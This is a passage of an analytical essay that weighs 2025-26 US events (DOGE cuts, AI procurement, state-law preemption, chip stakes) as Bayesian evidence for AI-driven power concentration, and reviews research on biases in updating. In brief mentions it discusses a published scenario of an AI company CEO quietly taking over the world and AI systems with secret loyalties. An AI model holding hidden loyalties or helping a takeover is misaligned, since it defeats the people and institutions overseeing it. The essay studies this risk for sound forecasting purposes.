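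These tools let the White House check thousands of documents for disobedience with little effort, as C predicts. But a president with the same aims could have used keyword searches, and Salvaggio mentions reports that the administration rejected research grants that way. Trump also sought control by purely legal means. Tech Policy Press' *February 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) describes an order he signed on 18 February 2025 that limited the independence of federal agencies.

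A more serious allegation is that DOGE scanned employees' messages for hostility to Musk or Trump. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* repeats this allegation from earlier reports. If an audit confirmed that AI had done this on a large scale, it would be good evidence for the control link, because human readers could not have read so many messages.

The group that was supposed to gain control has also broken up. Musk left the government, and agencies buy their AI from several competing companies. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details. Microsoft's Copilot appeared in 102 of the inventory's entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25. Trump tried to decide which AI every agency could use when he ordered them to stop using Claude, but he relied on his authority over federal purchasing.

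### Whether officials can still refuse

The administration has shown that it can overcome refusals without AI. A president has little need for AI to get around an official he can remove within days. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted giving DOGE access to the payment systems. The administration put him on leave, he retired, and DOGE got the access.

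Officials also still make many of the decisions that AI informs. At the IRS, most fraud-detection models produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an employee then decides whether to investigate. Salesforce, which supplies AI agents to several IRS offices, says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

The strongest sign of change came from the Department of Agriculture, which had lost 18% of its staff by January 2026. In October one of its IT officials said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). Such cuts could remove a check on improper orders without anyone planning it. Managers remove reviewers to save money, an AI system takes over their work, and nobody is left to refuse. Ordinary politics could explain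 every step until someone used the system to do what staff would have refused to do.

No public record describes an AI system carrying out an order that federal staff had refused, but this is less reassuring because agencies document their systems poorly. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lack some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. Agencies are supposed to report how they monitor these systems and how people can appeal. Because of the gaps in reporting, outsiders often cannot tell how much human judgement remains.

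The evidence on control and refusal therefore includes compliance tools and at least one department that says it lacks the people to check its AI, but no documented case of AI overriding a refusal. The probability of this evidence might be 0.5 to 0.6 under C and 0.4 to 0.6 under O, which gives a ratio between about 0.8 and 1.5. A ratio near 1.5 is reasonable for someone who thinks an ordinary administration would have been unlikely to use AI to enforce presidential orders.

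### A range for DOGE

The illustrative ranges are 0.9 to 1.2 for the cuts, 0.7 to 1.0 for substitution, and 0.8 to 1.5 for control and refusal. Their product is roughly 0.5 to 1.8, which would move a 30% prior for C to between 18% and 44%, and P(X) from 9.5% to between 7.6% and 11.5%.

The cuts may also make X easier to reach, even if they are not evidence about C. A future president could fill an empty post with an AI system without dismissing anyone, and people on two-year government contracts may be slower to challenge an order than officials with secure careers. If X is half a percentage point more likely with the cuts than without them, an analyst who had given cuts of this size a 50% chance beforehand should add only 0.25 points, and should remove that increase if a later administration rebuilds the permanent staff.

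## How vivid stories and selective news inflate updates

People update too far on events like the DOGE cuts partly because they judge an event by how well it fits a story, without asking how likely the event would be if the story were false. They also forget that reporters and campaigners choose events that make a good story, so people would hear of many such events even if AI had given nobody extra power.

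### Why a fuller story seems more likely

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

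The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since every future with both events includes the suspension. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and that the high answer raises their estimate of both happening together.

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. In the most famous demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some readers object that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the Istanbul forecasters could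 not have made a similar misreading, because each group saw only one of the two statements.

Expertise often didn't prevent the mistake. Practising doctors made it 91% of the time on average when judging combinations of symptoms. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when they saw the two statements about Linda side by side, but 36% still got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, so these rates don't measure how common it is in everyday life.

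Another of their experiments is closer to political commentary. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive made the killing seem more likely, even though it excluded the possibility that he had killed for some other reason.

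Adding a motive to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of AI could have the same effect. A wish to watch Americans without restraint would explain the demand, so the demand and the motive together may sound more believable than the demand alone.

### Imagining an outcome

A story can make an outcome seem more likely even if it adds no reasons to expect it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but it did not change their predictions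 of the team's record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. People seem to treat an outcome that comes easily to mind as a probable one.

Imagining detailed scenarios can inflate political experts' estimates too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimate for each outcome as they imagined how it could happen, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory, but they inflated their estimates more in this exercise, perhaps because they were more willing to take each new scenario seriously.

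A vivid story can distort a likelihood ratio if the observer imagines only one hypothesis in detail. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.25 under power concentration (C) and 0.20 under ordinary politics (O). The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which raises a 30% prior to 35%. If a vivid story about C leads the observer to estimate 0.50 instead of 0.25, the ratio becomes 2.5 and the posterior 52%. Writing an equally detailed story about O might bring the ratio back down, though Tetlock's results suggest that it could also inflate both probabilities.

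### Neglecting the rival hypothesis

People often don't look up the second probability at all. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, gave psychology students a puzzle about a pot from the sea floor. It was equally likely to have come from Coral Island or Shell Island, and it had a wide mouth and a curved handle. The students could uncover two of these four figures before deciding where it came from:

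| Feature | Share of Coral Island pots | Share of Shell Island pots |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who uncovers both Coral Island figures learns that most of that island's pots have each feature, and may decide that the pot came from there. But both features are more common on Shell Island. If they occur independently, the likelihood ratio for Coral Island is (61/66) × (52/58), or about 0.83, which lowers the probability that the pot came from there from 50% to 45%. The student should have uncovered the figures for the same feature on both islands.

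The students solved four such puzzles with different pots and figures. On the last one, 67% of the control group still chose two figures that could not form a ratio, and all of them named an island anyway. Doherty and colleagues, who had found the same habit in a 1979 experiment, call it pseudodiagnosticity. Lucky guesses reinforced the habit, and all 41 control students who chose badly on the third puzzle but guessed the right island chose badly again on the fourth. The students could at least peel off a sticker to see the right island. Political commentators get less correction because they have no such way to check whether C is true.

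Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that experiments like these don't establish a bias. In the standard version of the task, people already know one figure and may ask for one more. Someone who knows that a feature is common on one island, but knows nothing about the other, can reasonably assume a middling figure there. The known figure can then favour one island over the other, and a second figure about the same island may be the most useful one to request. Crupi and colleagues conclude that the standard results leave open whether people judge diagnosticity well.

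Their defence is less useful to someone interpreting political news, because P(E | O) is rarely completely unknown. An observer can find out how much crypto donors spent, or which mining companies the government bought stakes in. Someone who assumes a middling figure when a better one is available ignores the evidence for O.

### What people remember

People remember counts and stories differently. Evidence for O is often a count, such as the 29 of 43 federal stakes that were outside the chip industry, while evidence for C is more often a story, such as a president helping a disgraced chief executive get his job back.

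In *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023), 984 people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of a made-up product was positive. Before guessing, they saw a statistic that summarised many reviews, a story about a single review, or nothing. Statistics moved their guesses by about 20 percentage points at first, and stories by about 18. A day later, the effects had shrunk to about 5 points for statistics and about 12 for stories. The published article (2024) puts the loss at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

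Suppose a reader sees a story that raises their belief in C by 18 points and a statistic that lowers it by 20, for a net fall of 2 points. If each effect fades as it did in the experiment, a day later the reader is 7 points more confident in C than before reading either. Graeber and colleagues did not test opposing stories and statistics like this, but their averages illustrate how a balanced article could leave readers favoring the side the story supports.

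Correcting a false story doesn't fully undo its effect. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports a main experiment in which 1,500 people estimated how many analysts had rated made-up companies as good. They saw one analyst's verdict, sometimes with a story that matched it. In some cases they later learned that the verdict concerned a different company, so it should no longer have influenced their estimates. It still moved them by about 1 percentage point on its own and by 4.2 points when it came with a story.

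These effects are small, but they persisted when Musolff and colleagues told people in advance that the information was irrelevant. About a third of the stories' extra effect appeared among people who denied that the story had influenced them. Stories that made the company sound neither good nor bad had no extra effect. Some of the more alarming claims about DOGE are still unconfirmed, including the allegation that it used AI to scan employees' messages for disloyalty. If an audit disproved that allegation, people who had read about it might stay slightly more confident in C without knowing why. An observer who had written down their estimate before reading the allegation could return to that estimate.

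### A historical analogy and a published scenario

Comparing AI companies with the East India Company makes a good story. The company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly. Its army won control of Bengal in 1757, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes. Parliament, where it had friends and shareholders, lent it money in 1773 when it was close to collapse. The British state took over its territories only in 1858.

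AI companies resemble the East India Company in that they are rich, have allies in government, and understand their business better than the officials who are supposed to supervise them. But the same is true of many banks and oil companies, so these similarities are about as likely under O as under C. The East India Company ruled Bengal because it had its own soldiers and tax revenue, and no AI company has either. The analogy is more useful for identifying what would be strong evidence, such as an AI company keeping control of its systems while they ran part of an army.

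People also remember the East India Company because it conquered so much. The Muscovy and Levant Companies were English trading companies with royal monopolies too, but neither ruled a country. To infer from history what privileged companies tend to become, one has to count all of them.

In Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, each step follows plausibly from the one before. A reader may end up thinking the whole scenario is likely, although Kastner does not claim that it is. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all six happen is about 26%.

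Readers can also make the reverse mistake and doubt an outcome too much because one story about it is weak. Tversky and Kahneman noted that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. If X could come about by ten separate routes with a 1% chance each, its probability would be close to 10%, even though a critic could dismiss each one as far-fetched. A weak step in Kastner's scenario is a reason to doubt that scenario, but a much weaker reason to doubt X.

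A scenario can still justify raising P(X) if it shows a reader a route to X they had never considered, such as secretly loyal AI systems. But later retellings of the same idea should not raise it again. Such scenarios also don't affect the odds between C and O, since people would write them whether or not AI had already given anyone political power.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about present harms. However, the experiments measured concern, not how people judge whether a political event favours one explanation over another.

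### How events reach an observer

Even an observer who interprets every event correctly can reach a wrong estimate by forgetting that somebody chose which events to report.

In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several signals. The experiment tended to hide signals that disagreed with their first impression, much as a news feed might. Participants could have allowed for the missing signals, but a substantial fraction just averaged the ones they saw. Further tests suggested that many never thought about the hidden ones. The mistake was more common when the problem was more complex.

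Suppose 50 notable events involving AI and politics happen in a year. Each independently has a 10% chance of fitting the story of concentrating power if C is true and a 5% chance if O is true. If an observer picks one event at random and it fits, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.05, or 2.

Now suppose that a newsletter about AI and power looks through all 50 events and reports one that fits, if there is one. Its readers learn only that at least one event fitted:

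> P(at least one fit | C) = 1 − 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.995
>
> P(at least one fit | O) = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923

The ratio is 0.995 / 0.923, or about 1.08, which raises a 30% prior to 32%. The ratio of 2 would have raised it to 46%. The same story supports a smaller update here because the newsletter would almost certainly have found something to report under either hypothesis. A story is weaker evidence when the newsletter has more events to choose from. The ratio would be about 1.6 with ten events and almost exactly 1 with 200.

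An observer who checks all 50 events can do much better. If k of them fit, the ratio is 2 for each fit and 0.90 / 0.95 for each of the others:

> likelihood ratio = 2ᵏ × (0.90 / 0.95)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

| Events that fit, out of 50 | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct posterior from 30% | Posterior if the observer counts only the fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 6% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 21% | 77% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 55% | 93% |

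Three striking events in a year are evidence against C here, because C predicts five on average, even though three look like a pattern. Each of the other 47 events slightly favours O, and together they outweigh the three. An observer who leaves out the dull events will still update too far towards C, even after working out a careful ratio for every famous one.

There were far more than 50 events to choose from. States alone considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and the federal government bought stakes in dozens of companies. A writer who wanted five alarming examples could have found them in most of the ways 2025 and 2026 might have gone. The five cases became prominent partly because they looked alarming, whereas few people outside the industry will remember that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

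Selection can also hide evidence for C, such as secret loyalties or AI systems that agencies don't disclose. An observer therefore needs to ask what they would have heard under each hypothesis, rather than discount all alarming news.

### When people update too little

In many experiments, people change their estimates too little in response to evidence. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the classic example in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that it is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but the correct probability is 97%.

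Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra reds give a ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Someone who answers 75% has updated as if the ratio were 3. That is an update of about 5 decibels, when the evidence supports about 15.

Whether people underreact or overreact depends partly on the size of the ratio. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. The illustrative ratios for the five political cases are all close to 1, which makes them weak evidence of the kind people tend to overreact to. If auditors found a secret loyalty in a government AI system, that would be strong evidence, and the greater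 danger would be that people reacted too little.

Israeli intelligence made an error of this kind in 1973. Egypt had repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises, and when it did so again that autumn, analysts concluded that another exercise was the most likely explanation. The past exercises gave them a valid base rate, and the troop movements alone were weak evidence of an attack. But on 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which it would have had little reason to do for an exercise. The analysts had trouble explaining this but still considered war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked two days later.

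O could mislead people in the same way because it covers so many causes. Someone determined to see ordinary politics can attribute a donation to lobbying, a purge to presidential ambition and a subsidy to rivalry with China. Each explanation may be right, but the observer still has to estimate how probable the event was under it. Small ratios also matter in large numbers. Ten independent events, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability of C from 30% to 73%, but someone who dismissed each as ordinary would still be at 30%.

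### Remedies and their trial results

People err in both directions, so general advice to be more sceptical doesn't help much. A good remedy would make them respond more to strong evidence and less to weak evidence.

The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst then goes row by row, marking whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis and setting aside evidence that fits them all equally well. Finally, the analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

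Working across the rows correctly solves the puzzle about the pots, because the analyst must consider the same evidence under both hypotheses. But the marks can be crude. Heavy election spending is "consistent" with both C and O, as is every other event in the five cases, so a simple version of the table would treat a ratio of 1.5 as if it were 1.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem where probability theory gave the right answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The sample was small and one problem can't represent all intelligence work, but these results give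 little reason to rely on the method.

Simpler changes have done better in the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% when the students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. An analyst can use the same wording for politics by asking, "Of 100 administrations like this one, how many would have demanded the clause, and how many of those would have wanted it for mass surveillance?" This makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger.

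Practice with proper comparisons also helped. After each puzzle, Doherty and colleagues showed some of their students a third figure, which let them compare both islands on the same feature. The share who chose useful figures rose from 26% on the first puzzle to 71% on the fourth, compared with 20% to 33% in the control group. Most of the improvement came from students who saw the comparison after naming the wrong island. But only 38% of the students who ended with a good strategy, across both groups, could explain why it worked, so they might not have used it on a different problem.

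*On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reports five experiments with 567 students. The students chose diagnostic information (how likely the evidence was under each competing hypothesis) when the task was highly structured, but not when it was less so. News has almost no structure of this kind, so an analyst has to supply it, for instance with a form that stays incomplete until it includes both how likely the event would be if power-concentration risk were high and how likely it would be if the risk were low.

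Training has also worked outside the laboratory. In forecasting tournaments on world politics sponsored by the US intelligence community, Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, including how to use reference classes. Over four years, the trained forecasters were roughly 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. However, the tournament questions had clear answers within months, unlike the question of whether C is true.

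Forgetting statistics is a separate problem with a different remedy. Graeber and colleagues found that people recalled statistics better when given some context with them. Readers may remember for longer that two-thirds of federal stakes were outside the chip industry if they also remember the White House stopping U.S. Steel from idling its plant in Granite City.

To correct for selection, an observer can choose a rule for selecting events before seeing them. They could take every AI-related executive order, or pick 20 items at random each quarter from a general news archive, and estimate a likelihood ratio for each. Most of the ratios would be close to 1, and some would be below it. This takes more work than reading a newsletter, but even one quarter's sample would give some idea of how many unremarkable events there are for each striking one.

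## Adding up the five cases without double counting

None of the five cases is strong evidence for C or for O, but several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Whether these five do depends on how independent they are. The same president was behind most of them, and some of the same donors and the same investment boom contributed to several.

### When to multiply likelihood ratios

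An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of two events if the events are independent given each hypothesis. That is, assuming C is true, learning of one event doesn't change the probability of the other, and the same holds assuming O is true.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which presents a method for estimating whether AI systems are conscious, cites an example from Wittgenstein. A man doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Given the first copy, the second is certain to carry the story whether or not the story is true, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

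The rule for adding a detail to an event also works for combining events, whether they are independent, redundant or something in between. The analyst multiplies the ratios, estimating each one given the events already counted. The order of the events doesn't change the total, but it does change how much each event seems to contribute.

In a blog post on the same rule, Grossmann calls the simpler method of multiplying separate ratios convenient but rarely justified in practice. The method doesn't always produce a large error, because, as Renooij (2016) shows in *Evidence Evaluation*, the error from ignoring one dependency can offset the error from ignoring another. An analyst still has to look for the dependencies to know whether the errors offset each other.

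### Between 36% and 61%

Suppose each of five events has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and P(C) starts at 30%. If the events are independent given each hypothesis, the combined ratio is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and P(C) rises to 61%. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, like five copies of one newspaper, the ratio of 1.3 counts once and P(C) rises to 36%.

With P(X | C) at 20% and P(X | O) at 5%, five independent events raise P(X) from 9.5% to 14.2%, while a single piece of evidence raises it to 10.4%. Someone who counts one piece of evidence as five would therefore raise their estimate of the risk by more than five times the correct amount.

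### Causes that the cases share

The administration is the most important shared cause. Trump signed the order against state AI laws, told every agency to stop using Claude, negotiated the stakes in chip companies and created DOGE. Only the election spending came mainly from other people.

The donors connect the elections to the state laws, since Leading the Future spent money partly to get a federal override of those laws. Elon Musk gave far more than the AI networks did, led DOGE, and owned the company that sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The investment boom made many of the donors rich. It also made Nvidia so valuable that a president worried about its share price, and it gave officials more reason to want AI and the chips it runs on.

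Some of the evidence against C overlaps too. Public hostility to AI helps explain both the defeats in November and the failure to override state laws, so an analyst who counts it fully in each case will lean too far towards O.

The effect of the administration's habits looks like this:

> Causes: C or O → the administration's habits → each event
>
> What the analyst learns: one event → the administration's habits → the next event is less surprising, whether C or O is true

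Suppose an administration is either forceful, using every power it has over companies and officials, or cautious. It has a 75% chance of being forceful under C and a 50% chance under O. A forceful administration has an 80% chance of producing each of five events and a cautious one has a 20% chance, whichever hypothesis is true.

The first event then has a probability of 0.65 under C (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and 0.50 under O, a ratio of 1.3. Once it has happened, the probability that the administration is forceful is 0.92 under C and 0.80 under O. The second event is therefore more likely under both hypotheses than the first was, and its ratio is closer to 1.

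| Event | Probability if C, given earlier events | Probability if O, given earlier events | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 36% |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 38% |
| Third | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 39% |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 39% |
| Fifth | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 39% |

By the fifth event the analyst is almost certain that the administration is forceful, so more events of the same kind add almost nothing. The combined ratio for all the events can't exceed 0.75 / 0.50, or 1.5, however many there are.

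Even a combined ratio of 1.5 may be too high. Trump's administration sued California over net neutrality in 2018 and created Schedule F in 2020, when AI companies were far less wealthy than they are now. If he would have been just as forceful without AI, events that show only his forcefulness have a combined ratio of 1.

### The calculation with the ranges from the cases

The illustrative ranges were 0.5 to 1.4 for the elections, 0.63 to 1.43 for the state laws, 0.75 to 2.1 for the Anthropic dispute, 0.8 to 2.1 for the chip companies and 0.5 to 1.8 for DOGE. Multiplying the low ends gives about 0.09, and multiplying the high ends gives about 16.

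It is hard to say how much to narrow this range. The case estimates already allow for some of the overlap, because they include how Trump had treated law firms, universities and steelmakers. But they could all be wrong in the same direction. An analyst who underestimates how readily this administration uses unusual powers will set P(E | O) too low in four cases at once.

Knowing that the cases share causes isn't enough to determine how they are correlated either. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) proves that a common origin alone rules out no pattern of correlation between sources. Modeling the connections in detail would require inventing many more numbers. The Digital Consciousness Model treats related indicators as independent partly for this reason, although its creators call the assumption unrealistic.

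The table therefore adds up the cases in three ways. The top row treats them as fully separate, and the bottom row treats them as one piece of evidence whose weight is the average of the five in decibels. The middle row counts each case at half its weight, which makes the five worth two and a half separate cases. That seems about right for events that mostly go back to one administration, one set of donors and one boom, but the half weight is a judgement.

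| How separate the cases are | Combined likelihood ratio | P(C), from 30% | P(X), from 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate pieces of evidence | 0.09 to 16 | 4% to 87% | 5.6% to 18.1% |
| Worth two and a half | 0.31 to 4.0 | 12% to 63% | 6.7% to 14.5% |
| One piece of evidence | 0.62 to 1.7 | 21% to 43% | 8.2% to 11.4% |

These ranges are wide because each end assumes the most extreme ratio in all five cases. The midpoints of the five cases' ranges, measured in decibels, nearly cancel out. The elections, state laws and DOGE are slight evidence against C, while the Anthropic dispute and the chip deals are slight evidence for it. Even if all five cases are separate, the midpoints multiply to about 1.2, which raises P(C) to 34% and P(X) to 10.2%. At half weight, they give 32% and 9.8%.

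Double counting therefore matters most to people who read every case the same way. Someone at the top of all five ranges would reach 87% by treating the cases as separate, but 43% by treating them as one. None of these figures includes the effects the events themselves may have, such as the precedent set by the appeals court.

### Experiments on correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) studied it at the University of Bonn, and its main tests involved 234 people, mostly students. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers.

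Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. This second group had passed a quiz on how the computers produced the averages, so they could work out the original estimates. Both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.

In one round the container held 10 items, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average about 9.9 because A's estimate of 12 is part of every number. The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the separate estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw the overlapping ones. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds.

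Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrected fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). In the basic version, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping estimates and 0.05 with separate ones. Most people scored near 0 or 1. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the problem, but the median with overlapping estimates was still 0.65.

Participants could correct for the overlap once they noticed it, so the arithmetic was not the main difficulty. The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It returned when participants saw more messages based on the same two computers, although the calculation was no harder. Another group of 47 got both kinds of round and was told to pay attention to which kind they were in. Their median score was only 0.02.

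These participants had an exact description of how their information overlapped, which nobody has for political news. In an extension with real newspaper reports about overlapping economic forecasts, Enke and Zimmermann again found signs that people neglected the overlap. Their results suggest that an analyst should list the causes that events share before estimating any ratios.

A second opinion from an AI model may not help much if the model has learned from the same news. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. The overlap makes the AI's opinion less valuable, and the person makes things worse by counting the shared information twice.

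### Whether many weak signs can make a strong case

Someone who believes C could object that a sceptic can use shared causes to explain away any number of warning signs. Sinick's *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013) defends relying on many weak arguments when no decisive one exists. He gives six weak arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would fail only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick accepts that the objections to his arguments overlap somewhat, and he is around 90% confident in the claim.

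People may also underestimate how much separate signs add up to. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, the participants who overreacted to single weak signals reacted too little to the number of signals. Someone who follows the news could likewise make too much of each story and too little of a long run of unrelated ones.

The objection is correct about unrelated signs, but signs can look unrelated when they aren't. A comment under Sinick's post gives the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector and impressive people are joining it. An investment bubble would explain all three. Menon argues more generally, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent in the sense that probability theory requires.

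Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a better test: whether each new piece of evidence can rule out an explanation that the earlier pieces left standing. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He would have learned little by watching more of the same pollen. Instead, he found the same motion in other plants' pollen, which ruled out the first plant's unusual grains as the cause. He then found it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Although the experiments were very similar, together they helped later scientists argue that the motion came from molecules in the liquid.

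The five political cases are more varied than Brown's experiments, but they do worse on this test. Having a president who uses every power he has could explain most of what happened to the state laws, Anthropic, the chip companies and the civil service. The election spending doesn't depend on him, but it is slight evidence against C.

A believer in C could still argue that two of the cases are stronger evidence together than separately. DOGE removed officials who might have refused improper orders, and the Pentagon demanded AI without its supplier's limits. A leader who wanted a workforce that could not refuse orders would do both.

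Dependence can increase a later ratio in this way, so its effect needs to be estimated. The earlier estimate gave the Pentagon's demand a probability of 0.75 under C and 0.60 under O, a ratio of 1.25. Given the DOGE cuts, the probability under C might rise to 0.85. But the cuts also suggest a president who dislikes limits of any kind, which might raise the probability under O to 0.70. The ratio would then be about 1.2, so the combination adds nothing beyond the separate ratios. It would add a great deal if investigators found that officials had planned the cuts and the demand together.

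Many weak signs would make a strong case for C if each was somewhat more likely under C, if the analyst also counted the signs against C, and if Trump's habits could not explain them all. For example, AI companies might keep winning votes in a Congress whose members had campaigned against them, or gain similar power in a country without a president like Trump. Five such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and with no common cause other than C, would justify raising P(C) from 30% to 61%.
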